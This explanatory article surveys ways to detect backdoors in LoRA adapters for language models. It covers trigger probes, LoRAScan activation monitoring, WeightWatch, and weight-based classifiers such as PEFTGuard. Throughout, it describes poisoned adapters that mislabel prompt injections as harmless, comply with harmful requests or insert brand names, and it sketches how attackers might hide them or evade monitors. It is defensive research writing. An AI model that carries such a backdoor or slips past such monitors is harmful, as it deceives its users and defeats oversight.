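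### How rarely the trigger turns up

A larger test can measure side effects more precisely, but a backdoor might have none. The test then has to include the trigger itself. If the trigger appears in a fraction f of ordinary inputs, the chance that a random test of n inputs includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a trigger appears in one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A user would need around 3 million tests for a 95% chance. With 116 tests, the chance is about one in 8,600.

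A user would probably miss the backdoor even if the test set contained the trigger once. A classifier with 95.7% accuracy makes about 430 mistakes on 10,000 inputs, and one successful attack would add one more, lowering accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. The user would notice only by reading the mistakes individually and recognising that this one was different.

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and an attacker who invents a phrase could make the trigger much rarer. Rarity in ordinary text doesn't protect the user, because the danger comes from inputs that someone writes on purpose. Adding candidate triggers to the test prompts checks for such inputs directly, unlike enlarging the random sample.

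### Telling a fall from ordinary variation

A user who runs a very large test and finds that an adapter's true accuracy is 94.7% still has to decide whether that is lower than it should be.

Clean adapters trained on the same data with the same settings still differ, because training involves random choices. Lelle trained three clean adapters with different seeds, and they labelled 109, 111 and 112 of the 116 prompts correctly, a range of 2.6 percentage points. Lelle then used the same three seeds to train poisoned adapters with a longer trigger made mostly of common English words. These labelled 111, 111 and 112 prompts correctly, so the poisoned adapter did at least as well as the clean one at every seed. The poisoned adapters' attack success rates were 82%, 90% and 67%.

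Some of the variation between clean adapters may be specific to those 116 prompts. Any other variation would limit what even a perfect measurement of accuracy could reveal. If clean adapters normally range from 94% to 97%, a user who finds a true accuracy of 94.7% has no reason to suspect poisoning.

The user often doesn't know that range, either. In Lelle's threat model, the defender has a clean adapter for the same task only if they have trained one or trust someone else's. Most people download an adapter to avoid training their own. They can compare the adapter with the base model, but this mainly shows whether it is useful, and all four of Liu and colleagues' poisoned adapters beat the base model. The attacker wrote the adapter's description, so the score in it can't replace a clean reference.

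The attacker can also run the same tests before release and publish only an adapter that passes. The three clean scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If poisoned adapters varied as much, the best of five would score about 1.5 points above their average, so an attacker could hide an average loss of that size by training five adapters and publishing the best. A private test set would reduce this advantage, because the best score is partly due to luck on the attacker's prompts, but it would not help against an adapter that is accurate on ordinary inputs. A paper by Chen, Sun and colleagues for the 2026 NDSS security conference also presents evidence that a backdoored adapter can keep most of its performance on its intended task.

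### What adapters add to the problem

These calculations of sampling error and trigger rarity do not involve rank, so they apply equally to an adapter, a fully fine-tuned language model and Gu and colleagues' image networks.

Liu and colleagues argue in *LoRATK* that a full language model from an unknown developer rarely attracts many users, but that people are more willing to try an unknown developer's adapter because doing so takes little effort. A quick performance test may then be the only check they run. Training an adapter also takes little compute, so an attacker can more easily produce several and choose among them.

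People can also combine adapters, so the model they use may differ from the ones they tested. In 2024, Liu and colleagues merged a coding adapter with a mathematics adapter. When both were clean, the combination scored 31.4% on MathQA and 22.8% on MBPP. When the mathematics adapter contained the "Amazon" backdoor, the combination scored 30.5% and 19.8%, and inserted "Amazon" into 80% of its answers about OpenAI. Both scores were still above the base model's, so someone who compared only this combination with the base model would have seen an improvement on both tasks.

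Something other than a backdoor can cause a low score. When Liu and colleagues attached their clean coding adapter to Llama-2-chat, a related model for which they had not trained it, the MBPP score fell from 13.8% to 12.4%. The adapter with the "Amazon" backdoor scored 10.6% on Llama-2-chat, but its backdoor worked only 15% of the time, compared with 85% on the original model. A user who treated low scores as a sign of danger would have been more suspicious of this adapter on Llama-2-chat, even though the backdoor worked less often there.

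### When performance tests do help

Performance tests are more useful when the trigger is common. If a word appeared in 2% of ordinary inputs and always caused a mistake, accuracy would fall by two percentage points. A user with a clean adapter for comparison could detect this by giving both adapters the same 385 or so questions, provided they disagreed on nothing else. If the word appeared in one input in a thousand, accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a point, which would be hardly noticeable. But 10,000 test questions would produce about ten such mistakes, and someone reading them might notice that the questions all had a word in common.

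Lelle's experiments with Llama 3.2 1B may include a case like this. Two of the three poisoned adapters learned to respond to almost any text that began with "per", the first word of the trigger phrase. Average clean accuracy was 98.0% for the clean adapters and 94.8% for the poisoned ones, the largest gap in any of Lelle's comparisons. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the individual scores reported for the poisoned adapters average 96.0%, not 94.8%. The response to "per" may not have caused the gap, since ordinary prompts seldom begin with that word. The adapter with the weakest backdoor, which worked only about 30% of the time, also had the same clean accuracy as the one with the strongest.

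A backdoor can also affect the model's answers to ordinary inputs that don't contain the trigger, as when unrelated text overlaps with the trigger's direction in the rank-one example. How much this lowers the score depends on the output the attacker chose. A backdoor that makes a classifier answer "harmless" causes mistakes only on injections, so the user should also check the share of injections caught, not just overall accuracy. It would be easier to notice a chatbot inserting a brand name, because the name would look out of place in almost any answer.

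Heavy poisoning can damage performance on the task itself, although in Lelle's data, doubling the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 50 reduced the number of correct answers by only one. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025), the preprint of Chen and colleagues' paper, reports that Overpoison, a cruder attack used for comparison, produced adapters with very low task performance on three of the models tested. A simple accuracy check could catch such adapters, and a user would have reason to reject them even without suspecting a backdoor.

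Testing a wider range of tasks may also help. *JailbreakLoRA* reports that an attack is harder when the adapter must perform well on several tasks, because the attack and the tasks tend to interfere with each other during training. This interference might not lower performance on the task in the adapter's description, which the attacker has most reason to protect.

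## What running the adapter reveals

A user who suspects a backdoor can add possible triggers to the start of test prompts and see whether the answers change. They can also record what the adapter computes as it processes a prompt, which may expose a trigger that nobody thought to try. Lelle tested the first approach, and Obidov, Guo and colleagues tested the second.

### Scoring answers to candidate triggers

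Lelle's test uses a list of candidate phrases, called probes, and a set of prompts with known answers. For the prompt-injection classifiers, Lelle placed each probe before each of the 60 injections and recorded the share that the adapter then labelled harmless. If that share is r_p for probe p, and the list has m probes, the two statistics are

mean_attack_rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)/m

outlier_gap = (largest r_p) − mean_attack_rate

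Suppose a defender tries five probes on three adapters:

| Adapter | Injections labelled harmless, by probe | mean_attack_rate | outlier_gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 2% | 0.4% | 1.6 points |
| Narrow backdoor | 90%, 5%, 5%, 0%, 0% | 20% | 70 points |
| Broad backdoor | 60%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 40% | 50% | 10 points |

The gap is large when one probe works far better than the others, and the mean is high when many probes work. A defender needs both measures, because a backdoor that responds to almost every probe can have a small gap.

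The test is simple here because the classifier has two labels, so "harmless" is the only wrong answer to an injection. A chatbot can go wrong in many ways, so a defender would first have to decide which changes in its answers count as suspicious.

### Results with and without a good guess

The trigger in Lelle's main experiments was a citation of one section of RFC 8472. An RFC is a numbered document that describes an internet protocol or standard. The full list of 21 probes contained the trigger, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical standards, five rare phrases and five claims of authority. Lelle ran all 21 probes on 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples, then recalculated the statistics for two shorter lists.

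| Probes | Statistic | AUC | Poisoned adapters caught with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the exact trigger | Either | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | outlier_gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| 15, without any RFC citation | mean_attack_rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 (87%) |

Removing the exact trigger made no difference as long as other RFC citations stayed on the list. Without those citations, the test missed a few adapters, all with weak backdoors. These adapters were trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and backdoors at those counts worked only 31–56% of the time on average.

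The thresholds are so low that a few changed answers can determine whether an adapter is flagged. With the 20-probe list, Lelle flagged any adapter whose gap exceeded 2.5 percentage points or whose mean exceeded 0.8%, the highest values among the clean adapters. One changed answer in 60 is 1.7 points, so a clean adapter would reach a gap of 2.5 points if one probe changed two answers and the mean was 0.8%.

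The test's threshold also depends on just four clean adapters. A fifth from the same population would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all four and being flagged. The test raised no false alarms on those four, but its false-alarm rate on new clean adapters could still be around 20%.

### Why one RFC citation stands in for another

Lelle tried 42 probes from ten categories to find out what the adapters had learned to recognise. The table shows how often each kind of probe made the adapter label an injection harmless.

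| Probe | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards with a section number | 20% | 17% |
| Other standards without a section number | 16% | 18% |
| A section number alone | 3% | 5% |
| Rare, unrelated phrases | 3% | 3% |

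Nearly all of the effect came from "RFC" and a document number, although Lelle had expected the adapter to learn a general pattern, such as any technical authority followed by a section number. Lelle calls this token-level generalisation: the backdoor spreads to phrases that share a key token with the trigger, but mostly not to phrases that share only its form or meaning. The name is slightly inaccurate, because lower-case "rfc" worked just as well, and a tokeniser would normally encode it differently. A plausible explanation is that both spellings have a large component along the update's input direction, like the overlapping text in the rank-one example.

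The generalisation appeared only as the backdoor became reliable. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations with a section number worked 26% of the time. With 25 examples, those rates rose to 100% and 92%.

Trying technical citations in general can reveal a strong backdoor, although Lelle concludes that a defender who does this would miss it entirely. A 17% response to other standards is of little use to an attacker, but it is far above the near-zero response of a clean adapter. One citation of an ISO standard drew a 35–38% response from the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples, which is why the list without RFC citations still caught the strong backdoors.

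### A trigger that spread less

Lelle also probed the three adapters that had the longer trigger, a claim of administrator authority. The backdoor again responded to close variants. On one adapter, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, two versions with a single word or code changed worked 78% of the time, and a version in capitals worked 42% of the time. No unrelated category, including RFC citations, worked more than 3% of the time on average.

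When the list of probes included the trigger and its variants, the poisoned adapters had an outlier_gap of between 64 and 83 points. Without those probes, their gaps were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, and a clean adapter's was 2.9, so outlier_gap no longer distinguished poisoned from clean. The mean_attack_rate did slightly better, at 1.4%, 0.8% and 1.9% for the poisoned adapters and 0.4% for the clean one. The 0.8% threshold would catch two of the three poisoned adapters, and the other is on the boundary.

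The same experiment contains a false alarm that Lelle does not discuss. With the full list of 45 probes, the clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, above the 2.5-point threshold. The largest of 45 results tends to be higher by chance than the largest of 21. A defender who lengthens the list to cover more triggers should therefore recalculate the threshold on clean adapters.

Lelle suggests that the first trigger spread widely because it contained one rare token that the adapter could use as a shortcut, while the second had none. This is a guess based on only two triggers, and it doesn't explain the Llama 3.2 1B adapters, which had the same RFC trigger and mostly learned to respond to its first word, "per". A rare phrase beginning with "perfunctory", chosen as a control that should have no effect, triggered the two adapters with strong backdoors 85–90% of the time. A list designed for one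 model may therefore work well or badly on another for reasons the defender cannot predict.

### Using the same threshold on other models

The 2.5-point threshold also separated clean adapters from poisoned ones on two models that weren't used to set it. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a clean adapter had a gap of 1.6 points, and six poisoned ones had gaps between 38 and 85. On Llama 3.2 1B, the clean adapter had a gap of 1.2 points, and the three poisoned ones had gaps between 17 and 60, even though one of their backdoors worked only about 30% of the time.

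All nine poisoned adapters were far above the threshold, so its exact value hardly mattered for catching them. But the experiments included only one clean adapter per model, so they provide almost no evidence about false alarms. The probes also overlapped with what each adapter had learned. The Qwen list contained RFC citations, and on Llama many probes happened to begin with "per". Lelle did not test the second trigger on either model, though the probes had failed on it.

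### Finding candidates without guessing

A model sometimes repeats text it saw in training, so a defender could let it write freely and look for traces of the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of this idea on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. A score calculated from the model's internal activity ranked this text second of the 512, between two strings of numbers. A defender who read the few highest-ranked texts would have found the backdoor's subject but not its trigger.

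Another option is to search for phrases that change the adapter's answers. Lelle tried a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, which started from 64 random six-token phrases and improved them by replacing one token at a time. It perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle describes this as an easy test with backdoors at full strength, but the poisoned adapters were each trained on only 15 poisoned examples, and in the main experiments that number gave a backdoor success rate of 31%. If these adapters were similar, the result is more impressive than Lelle suggests, though six adapters is still a very small sample.

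A third method, STRIP, tests individual prompts. It adds random harmless text to a prompt in several ways and measures how uncertain the model's answer becomes. In the original method, unusual certainty is suspicious because a trigger should keep the answer fixed. Lelle found the reverse on triggered prompts, where the clean adapters identified the injections with high certainty and the poisoned ones were uncertain between the two labels. STRIP's AUC was 0, meaning it ranked every clean adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. Before relying on a signal, a defender has to check whether high or low values indicate poisoning on the task at hand.

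### How LoRAScan monitors an adapter

LoRAScan, a method from Obidov and colleagues, checks each incoming prompt while the model reads it, without needing a list of possible triggers. It rejects the prompt if the adapter reacts unusually strongly to a few of its tokens. It measures this reaction in the middle of the adapter, after A has compressed the input to r numbers and before B expands them.

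The defender sets it up once for each adapter, using 40 ordinary prompts:

1. At each insertion site, record the size of A's output for every token of every prompt.
2. Calculate a spike score for each prompt at each site.
3. Find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each site's scores, and keep the 5% of sites with the smallest σ.
4. Combine the scores from those sites into one score per prompt, and use the 40 results to set a rejection threshold.

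If M is the largest reading among a prompt's tokens and ā is the average reading, the spike score at a site is

s = M × ln(1 + M/ā)

It increases with the size of the largest reading and with how far that reading stands out from the rest. Here are three invented prompts:

| Prompt | Largest reading (M) | Average reading (ā) | Spike score (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 1 | 2.20 |
| With a trigger | 3 | 1.1 | 3.95 |
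| High on every token | 3 | 3 | 2.08 |

The last prompt has the same largest reading as the triggered prompt, but the last prompt scores lower than the ordinary one because no token's reading stands out from the rest.

LoRAScan then measures how unusual each score is for its site, and averages over the chosen sites:

S = average of (s − μ)/σ

Suppose LoRAScan monitors two sites. At the first, μ is 2.2 and σ is 0.25, so the triggered prompt's score of 3.95 is 7 standard deviations above the mean. At the second, the prompt's score is 5 standard deviations above the mean, so S is 6. If σ at the first site were 1.75, the same score of 3.95 would be only 1 standard deviation above the mean, which is why LoRAScan favors sites where scores vary little.

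Halving every reading at a site also halves the standard deviation, so ranking sites by low standard deviation favours those with small readings as well as those with steady ones. Dividing each site's standard deviation by its mean before ranking would remove this bias, although Obidov and colleagues do not report trying it.

The rejection threshold is

τ = median + 4.45 × MAD

where the median is that of the 40 clean values of S, and MAD is their median distance from it. With a median of 0 and a MAD of 0.5, τ is about 2.2, so LoRAScan rejects the triggered prompt before the model starts to answer. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, this threshold would be three standard deviations above the mean, and about one clean prompt in 740 would exceed it.

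### How well it worked

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 poisoned adapters from *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences. The adapters covered five model families, five ways of constructing a trigger and three target behaviours: complying with harmful requests (jailbreak), inserting negative remarks and refusing harmless requests. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones.

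They compared it with three other detectors. ONION looks for words that don't fit the text by deleting one token at a time and measuring how much more predictable the rest becomes to GPT-2, a small language model (*Expose Backdoors on the Way*, 2022). *ConfGuard* (2025) introduced a method that looks for long runs of output tokens to which the model gives unusually high probability. BEAT adds the incoming prompt to a harmful request and checks whether this changes how likely the model is to refuse. The table combines the results for the five model families.

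| Detector | Jailbreak triggers rejected | Negative-remark triggers rejected | Refusal triggers rejected | Clean prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97.4% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| ONION | 67.1% | 73.1% | 73.6% | 94.4% |
| ConfGuard | 24.3% | 4.2% | 100% | 60.7% |
| BEAT | 33.8% | 19.1% | 0.1% | 93.4% |

ConfGuard's perfect score on refusals makes sense, because refusals use stock phrases that a model predicts with high confidence. On the negative-remark task, it rejected about 62% of clean prompts and only 4% of triggered ones, so its signal was reversed, as STRIP's was for Lelle. Obidov and colleagues kept each rival method's original settings, and retuning them for these adapters might have narrowed the difference.

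Another comparison covered seven defences that change the model or how it generates text. Without any defence, the target behaviour appeared on 97.4% of triggered prompts. Further training on clean data reduced this to 9.1% but raised the rate on clean prompts from 3.2% to 7.8%. With the other six defences, the rate on triggered prompts averaged 91.2%. With LoRAScan it was 1.5%, but this figure largely restates LoRAScan's detection rate, because a prompt it rejects never gets an answer.

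### What the false alarms would cost

Passing 96.59% of clean prompts means rejecting 3.41%, so a service that receives 10,000 clean prompts a day would turn away about 341. In the test, the rejection rate varied widely between adapters, from 0.2% (20 prompts a day) to 7.3% (730 a day).

If the service also received 10 triggered prompts a day, LoRAScan would reject nearly all of them, along with the 341 clean ones. Only about 3% of the rejected prompts would be attacks, so an investigator would have to read about 36 to find one. If the adapter had no backdoor, every rejected prompt would be clean. Rejection might be acceptable when the user can rephrase a question, but less so when the adapter screens customer messages and nobody reads the ones it drops.

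A false-alarm rate of 3.41% is also about 25 times what the normal distribution predicts. One likely reason is that LoRAScan uses the same 40 prompts for every step of the setup. It favours sites that happened to vary little on those prompts, so the sites will vary more than expected on new ones. The prompts also come from Stanford Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and may not resemble those that a specialised adapter receives. A defender could use one set of clean prompts to choose the sites and a larger set, taken from the adapter's real work, to set the threshold.

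The check adds little delay. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and checking each prompt took about 30 milliseconds, compared with 59 for ConfGuard, 163 for BEAT and 14 for ONION. At 10,000 prompts a day, checking the prompts would take about five minutes of computing.

### Which sites carry the signal

Obidov and colleagues repeated the test with different sets of sites, and with measurements taken after B instead of after A.

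| Sites monitored | Triggered prompts rejected, after A | Triggered prompts rejected, after B | Clean prompts passed, after A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% with least variation | 98.5% | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| A random 5% | 54.9% | 47.6% | 98.5% |
| First adapted layer | 48.2% | 40.4% | 98.9% |
| Last adapted layer | 12.4% | 12.5% | 98.3% |
| All sites | 81.2% | 75.2% | 97.7% |

Monitoring every site was worse than monitoring a well-chosen few, because the average includes many sites where the trigger has little effect. If 10 sites each had a score of 6 and another 186 had 0.5, the average would be 0.78. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the selected sites, since they also rejected more clean prompts than any other set. But catching 17 percentage points more of the attacks seems worth an extra 1.1 points of false alarms.

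These results show where a trigger is easiest to detect, which may not be where the rule is stored. *LLM Forensics* studied language models that switch languages when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. It found that some internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but that features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. LoRAScan only needs to detect the trigger, but a defender should not expect to repair an adapter by deleting the updates at the sites LoRAScan selects.

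### What the test leaves out

The 75 adapters used only a few triggers. *BackdoorLLM* describes one attack that inserted an invented word, another that inserted a fixed phrase about the current year, and two that inserted several such phrases, separately or together. ONION, which uses only the text, had identical results for all five model families, so the 12,475 triggered prompts were probably the same 2,495 repeated five times. Obidov and colleagues give a standard error of 0.11 points for the detection rate, but this figure treats all 12,475 prompts as independent and makes the result look more certain than it is.

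One of the attacks, VPI, originally used a topic as its trigger, so any discussion of that topic would activate the backdoor. In BackdoorLLM, it uses a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. A topic trigger could affect many tokens a little instead of a few tokens a lot, and the spike score gives less weight to that pattern. Nobody has yet shown that LoRAScan would detect a topic trigger.

Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan only on poisoned adapters, and measured false alarms by sending clean prompts through them. Sending the triggered prompts through clean adapters would show whether an odd word causes a spike even without a backdoor. If it does, LoRAScan partly detects unusual text, and rare names or technical terms might set it off.

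The attackers in the test did not know about LoRAScan either, so the 98.49% applies to attackers who were not trying to evade it. Obidov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could train an adapter to avoid such spikes, but they did not test one.

Obidov and colleagues also suggest an extension for removing triggers from prompts. The defender would hide one token of a rejected prompt at a time and watch for a fall in the prompt's score, which would point to the token responsible. This could also help with probing, because a defender could put the suspicious token in front of other prompts and see whether the answers change. That would supply the good guess that Lelle's test needs.

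### Why a narrow bottleneck can help the defender

What an adapter adds at a site depends only on the r numbers that A produces, so the adapter can react differently to a trigger only if the trigger changes those numbers. At rank 16, a defender has 16 numbers to watch at each site instead of 4,096.

The rank-one example shows how much this can help. The trigger raises the input's component along v from 0.05 to 3. For an input of length 64, this changes the overall length by about a tenth of a percent, too little to notice among the ordinary differences between tokens. A's output is a single number, and the trigger increases it 60-fold.

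Triggered and clean prompts are much harder to tell apart in real adapters, because the same r numbers are also used for the adapter's legitimate task. In the 75 adapters, a triggered prompt's spike score was typically 1.78 times as high as a clean prompt's. Averaging over several steady sites made this modest difference reliable.

A defender can also use the adapter to choose which directions in the model's internal activity to examine. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, studied a model with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, and searched its internal activity for the main directions in which prompts differed. The triggered prompts stood apart when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained only 10, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to include. Looking for signs of harmful content may not work either,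 because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful prompt resemble that of a harmless one. Directions taken from the adapter's update avoid both problems because they show what the adapter responds to or changes, whatever the subject of the prompt.

The bottleneck gives no protection when the base model itself recognises the trigger. When Wang and colleagues used one fixed vector to give Gemma a trigger rule, the added component was the same for every prompt, so monitoring it would have revealed nothing.

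### What merging hides

After a user merges an adapter by adding ΔW to W₀, the layer computes (W₀ + ΔW)h in a single step and never produces the r numbers that LoRAScan monitors. The model's answers stay the same apart from rounding, so Lelle's probes still work.

The signal is much weaker once the adapter is merged into the original matrix. In the rank-one example, the original matrix turns an input of length 64 into an output of length about 82. The trigger adds a movement of 6 along u. If that movement is at right angles to the rest of the output, the total length rises to about 82.2, an increase of about 0.3%. A defender who kept the adapter separate would see its contribution grow from 0.1 to 6.

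Obidov and colleagues argue that merging dilutes the signal, citing the poor results of the other detectors. Those results don't isolate the effect of merging, because ONION doesn't inspect the model and ConfGuard inspects only its output. Both should therefore perform about equally well on a merged model and a separate adapter. A direct test would compare measurements inside the same adapters before and after merging.

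A defender who has the original base model can recover the update by subtracting W₀ from the merged matrix. Storing the merged matrix in 16-bit numbers introduces rounding errors, but in the rank-one example the largest singular value of these errors would be only about 0.004, compared with 2 for the update. The defender can then split the recovered update into two thin matrices, which may differ from the original A and B but have the same product.

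Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. It finds the 20 strongest directions of this weight change for the attention output projection and down_proj in each layer, then tracks how closely the model's activity aligns with each direction. It flags a prompt when any of these values falls outside the range seen so far. In nine setups, it flagged 93–100% of triggered responses with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The setups included both LoRA adapters from BackdoorLLM and fully fine-tuned models, so the method doesn't require the weight change to be low-rank.

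The false-alarm rate falls as WeightWatch monitors more prompts. The nth prompt has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% would take about 256,000 ordinary prompts. The directions are not independent, so the actual rate can be low after far fewer prompts.

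Without the base model, the defender can't subtract its weights from the fine-tuned ones. Zhong and Raghunathan tried taking the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to nearly random on others. The same problem arises when someone publishes a merged model without saying which base it came from. If the base is known but several adapters were merged, subtraction recovers only their combined change, so the defender could detect a backdoor but not tell which adapter contained it.

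With a trusted base model, one can also test an adapter without inspecting its weights. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful and harmless prompts, none containing a trigger, to a base model with and without an adapter. In each layer, they subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones to get a "refusal direction", then measured the cosine similarity between the two models' directions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a clean mathematics adapter changed the direction moderately, and five poisoned adapters changed it considerably more.

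This comparison may depend on what the backdoors did. All five made the model comply with harmful requests, so their training data contained harmful answers, which could shift the refusal direction even without a trigger. A backdoor that inserts a brand name or mislabels an injection might not shift that direction. One clean adapter also isn't enough to measure how much the direction normally varies, and some legitimate training changes how a model refuses.

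Huo and colleagues also used the refusal directions to suppress the backdoors by adding a correction to the model's activity in its last eight layers. On the same Llama model, the average attack success rate fell from 73.7% to 40.2%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 70.6% to 69.2%. About two in five attacks still worked, so the correction would not make a suspect adapter safe to use.

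## What the adapter's weights reveal

Testing an adapter by running it takes computing time and often a good guess at the trigger. Inspecting the weights requires neither, so a repository could in principle screen every uploaded adapter. But nobody knows in advance what a backdoor looks like in the weights, so researchers have trained large sets of clean and poisoned adapters and looked for measurable differences between them.

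### A classifier trained on whole adapters

In *PEFTGuard* (2024), Sun, Cong and colleagues trained a neural network to tell poisoned adapters from clean ones. They presented the work at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own.

The method needs labelled examples, so Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters called PADBench. Some of the poisoned adapters respond to a rare word and some to a fixed sentence. Others respond to a particular sentence structure or to text in a biblical style. The classifier processes each adapter in three steps:

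1. Multiply B by A at each insertion site. The resulting update has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, so one classifier can handle several ranks.
2. Stack the updates. Most of the adapters modify only the query and value projections. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.
3. Condense the stack with a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters across every part of its input, and pass the result to an ordinary neural network that labels the adapter clean or poisoned.

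The main tests used a separate classifier for each combination of dataset and attack, trained on 80% of the adapters and tested on the other 20%. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% in all 11 combinations. Classifiers trained for six other base models scored in the same range. A classifier trained on only 100 adapters still reached 97%.

Accuracy was also 100% when the adapters modified only one projection, whether query, key or value. Any one of these projections can therefore carry enough evidence of poisoning, at least when the adapter has nowhere else to store what it learns.

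#### Attacks the classifier had not seen

The people who run a repository would not know which kind of attack to expect, so Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on one kind of trigger and tested it on another. The table shows some of the results for adapters that sort news stories by topic.

| Trigger in training | Trigger in test | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | Biblical style | 95.3% | 0.986 |
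| Fixed sentence | Biblical style | 64.3% | 0.965 |
| Fixed sentence | Rare word | 54.3% | 0.851 |
| Biblical style | Sentence structure | 50.0% | 0.849 |
| Rare word | Fixed sentence | 50.0% | 0.670 |

Of the 12 possible transfers, only the one in the first row worked well. In the other 11, accuracy was between 50% and 64.3%. If half of the test adapters were poisoned, a classifier that gave every adapter the same label would score 50%.

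The AUCs are much better than the accuracies because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks the adapters, while accuracy also depends on the threshold it uses to separate clean from poisoned. In the second row, the classifier ranked 96.5% of clean-poisoned pairs correctly but used the wrong threshold. A defender might fix this by choosing a new threshold from the scores of clean adapters, without any examples of the new attack. In the last row, the ranking was poor, so a new threshold would help much less.

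Training on more varied attacks also helped. Three classifiers were each trained on three kinds of trigger, using a method that pulls adapters of the same class together. Averaging their weights produced a classifier that was between 90% and 95% accurate on the fourth kind.

Rank made little difference to accuracy. A classifier trained on rank-256 adapters was right 98.7% of the time on rank-8 adapters and 96% of the time on rank-2,048 adapters, the highest rank tested.

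The training method mattered more. AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that adjusts the rank at each site during training. A classifier trained on standard adapters had an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of 0 on AdaLoRA adapters, because it scored every clean adapter as more likely to be poisoned than every poisoned one. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters labelled them all correctly. The weights therefore contained clear evidence of poisoning, but a defender who relied on the standard classifier would have misread it.

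Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier cannot easily be moved between base models, because each new input size needs a new classifier. They also leave open what the classifier recognises. A network that takes in a billion numbers can pick up any difference between the backdoored and clean adapters, including differences unrelated to triggers.

### Five statistics for each projection

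Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use far fewer numbers, only 20 per adapter. They compute five statistics for the update to each of the four attention projections. Two of these, the largest singular value and the Frobenius norm, measure the size of the update, and the other three describe its shape.

If the singular values are σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_r, let p_j be the share of their total that belongs to σ_j. Spectral concentration is the largest share, p₁. Spectral entropy takes all the shares into account:

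H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_r ln p_r)

Entropy is zero when all the strength lies in one direction and reaches its maximum, ln r, when the strength is equal in every direction. Here are the statistics for two short lists of singular values with the same total:

| Statistic | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 4 | 7 |
| Frobenius norm | 5.48 | 7.21 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.40 | 0.70 |
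| Spectral entropy | 1.28 | 0.94 |

For the second list, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The first contributes −0.7 × ln 0.7 = 0.25 to the entropy and the others contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. The maximum for four directions is ln 4, or 1.39. Higher concentration and lower entropy both indicate that the update relies on fewer directions.

The last statistic, kurtosis, measures how much the entries of ΔW are dominated by a few unusually large ones. It is 3 for normally distributed entries. Kurtosis is partly another measure of concentration. If the entries of every input and output direction were independent and normally distributed, the kurtosis of the update would be about

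3 + 6(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_r⁴)/(σ₁² + … + σ_r²)²

This gives 5.4 for the first list and 8.3 for the second. In a real adapter, kurtosis can also rise because a direction has a few very large entries, which the singular values do not show.

Doubling an update doubles its largest singular value and its norm but leaves its concentration, entropy and kurtosis unchanged. These three shape statistics are therefore less sensitive to the length and speed of training. All five statistics depend only on the product BA, so they are the same for every pair of matrices that gives the same update.

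Calculating the singular values of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is slow, but a low-rank update BA allows a shortcut. The software factorises B into Q_B R_B and the transpose of A into Q_A R_A. Within each Q matrix, the columns have length one and are at right angles to one another. The small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ therefore has the same non-zero singular values as BA, and at rank 16 it has only 256 entries.

The detector is a logistic regression. It puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight learned from labelled adapters, adds the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. It flags the adapter if the score reaches a threshold.

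### How well the detector worked

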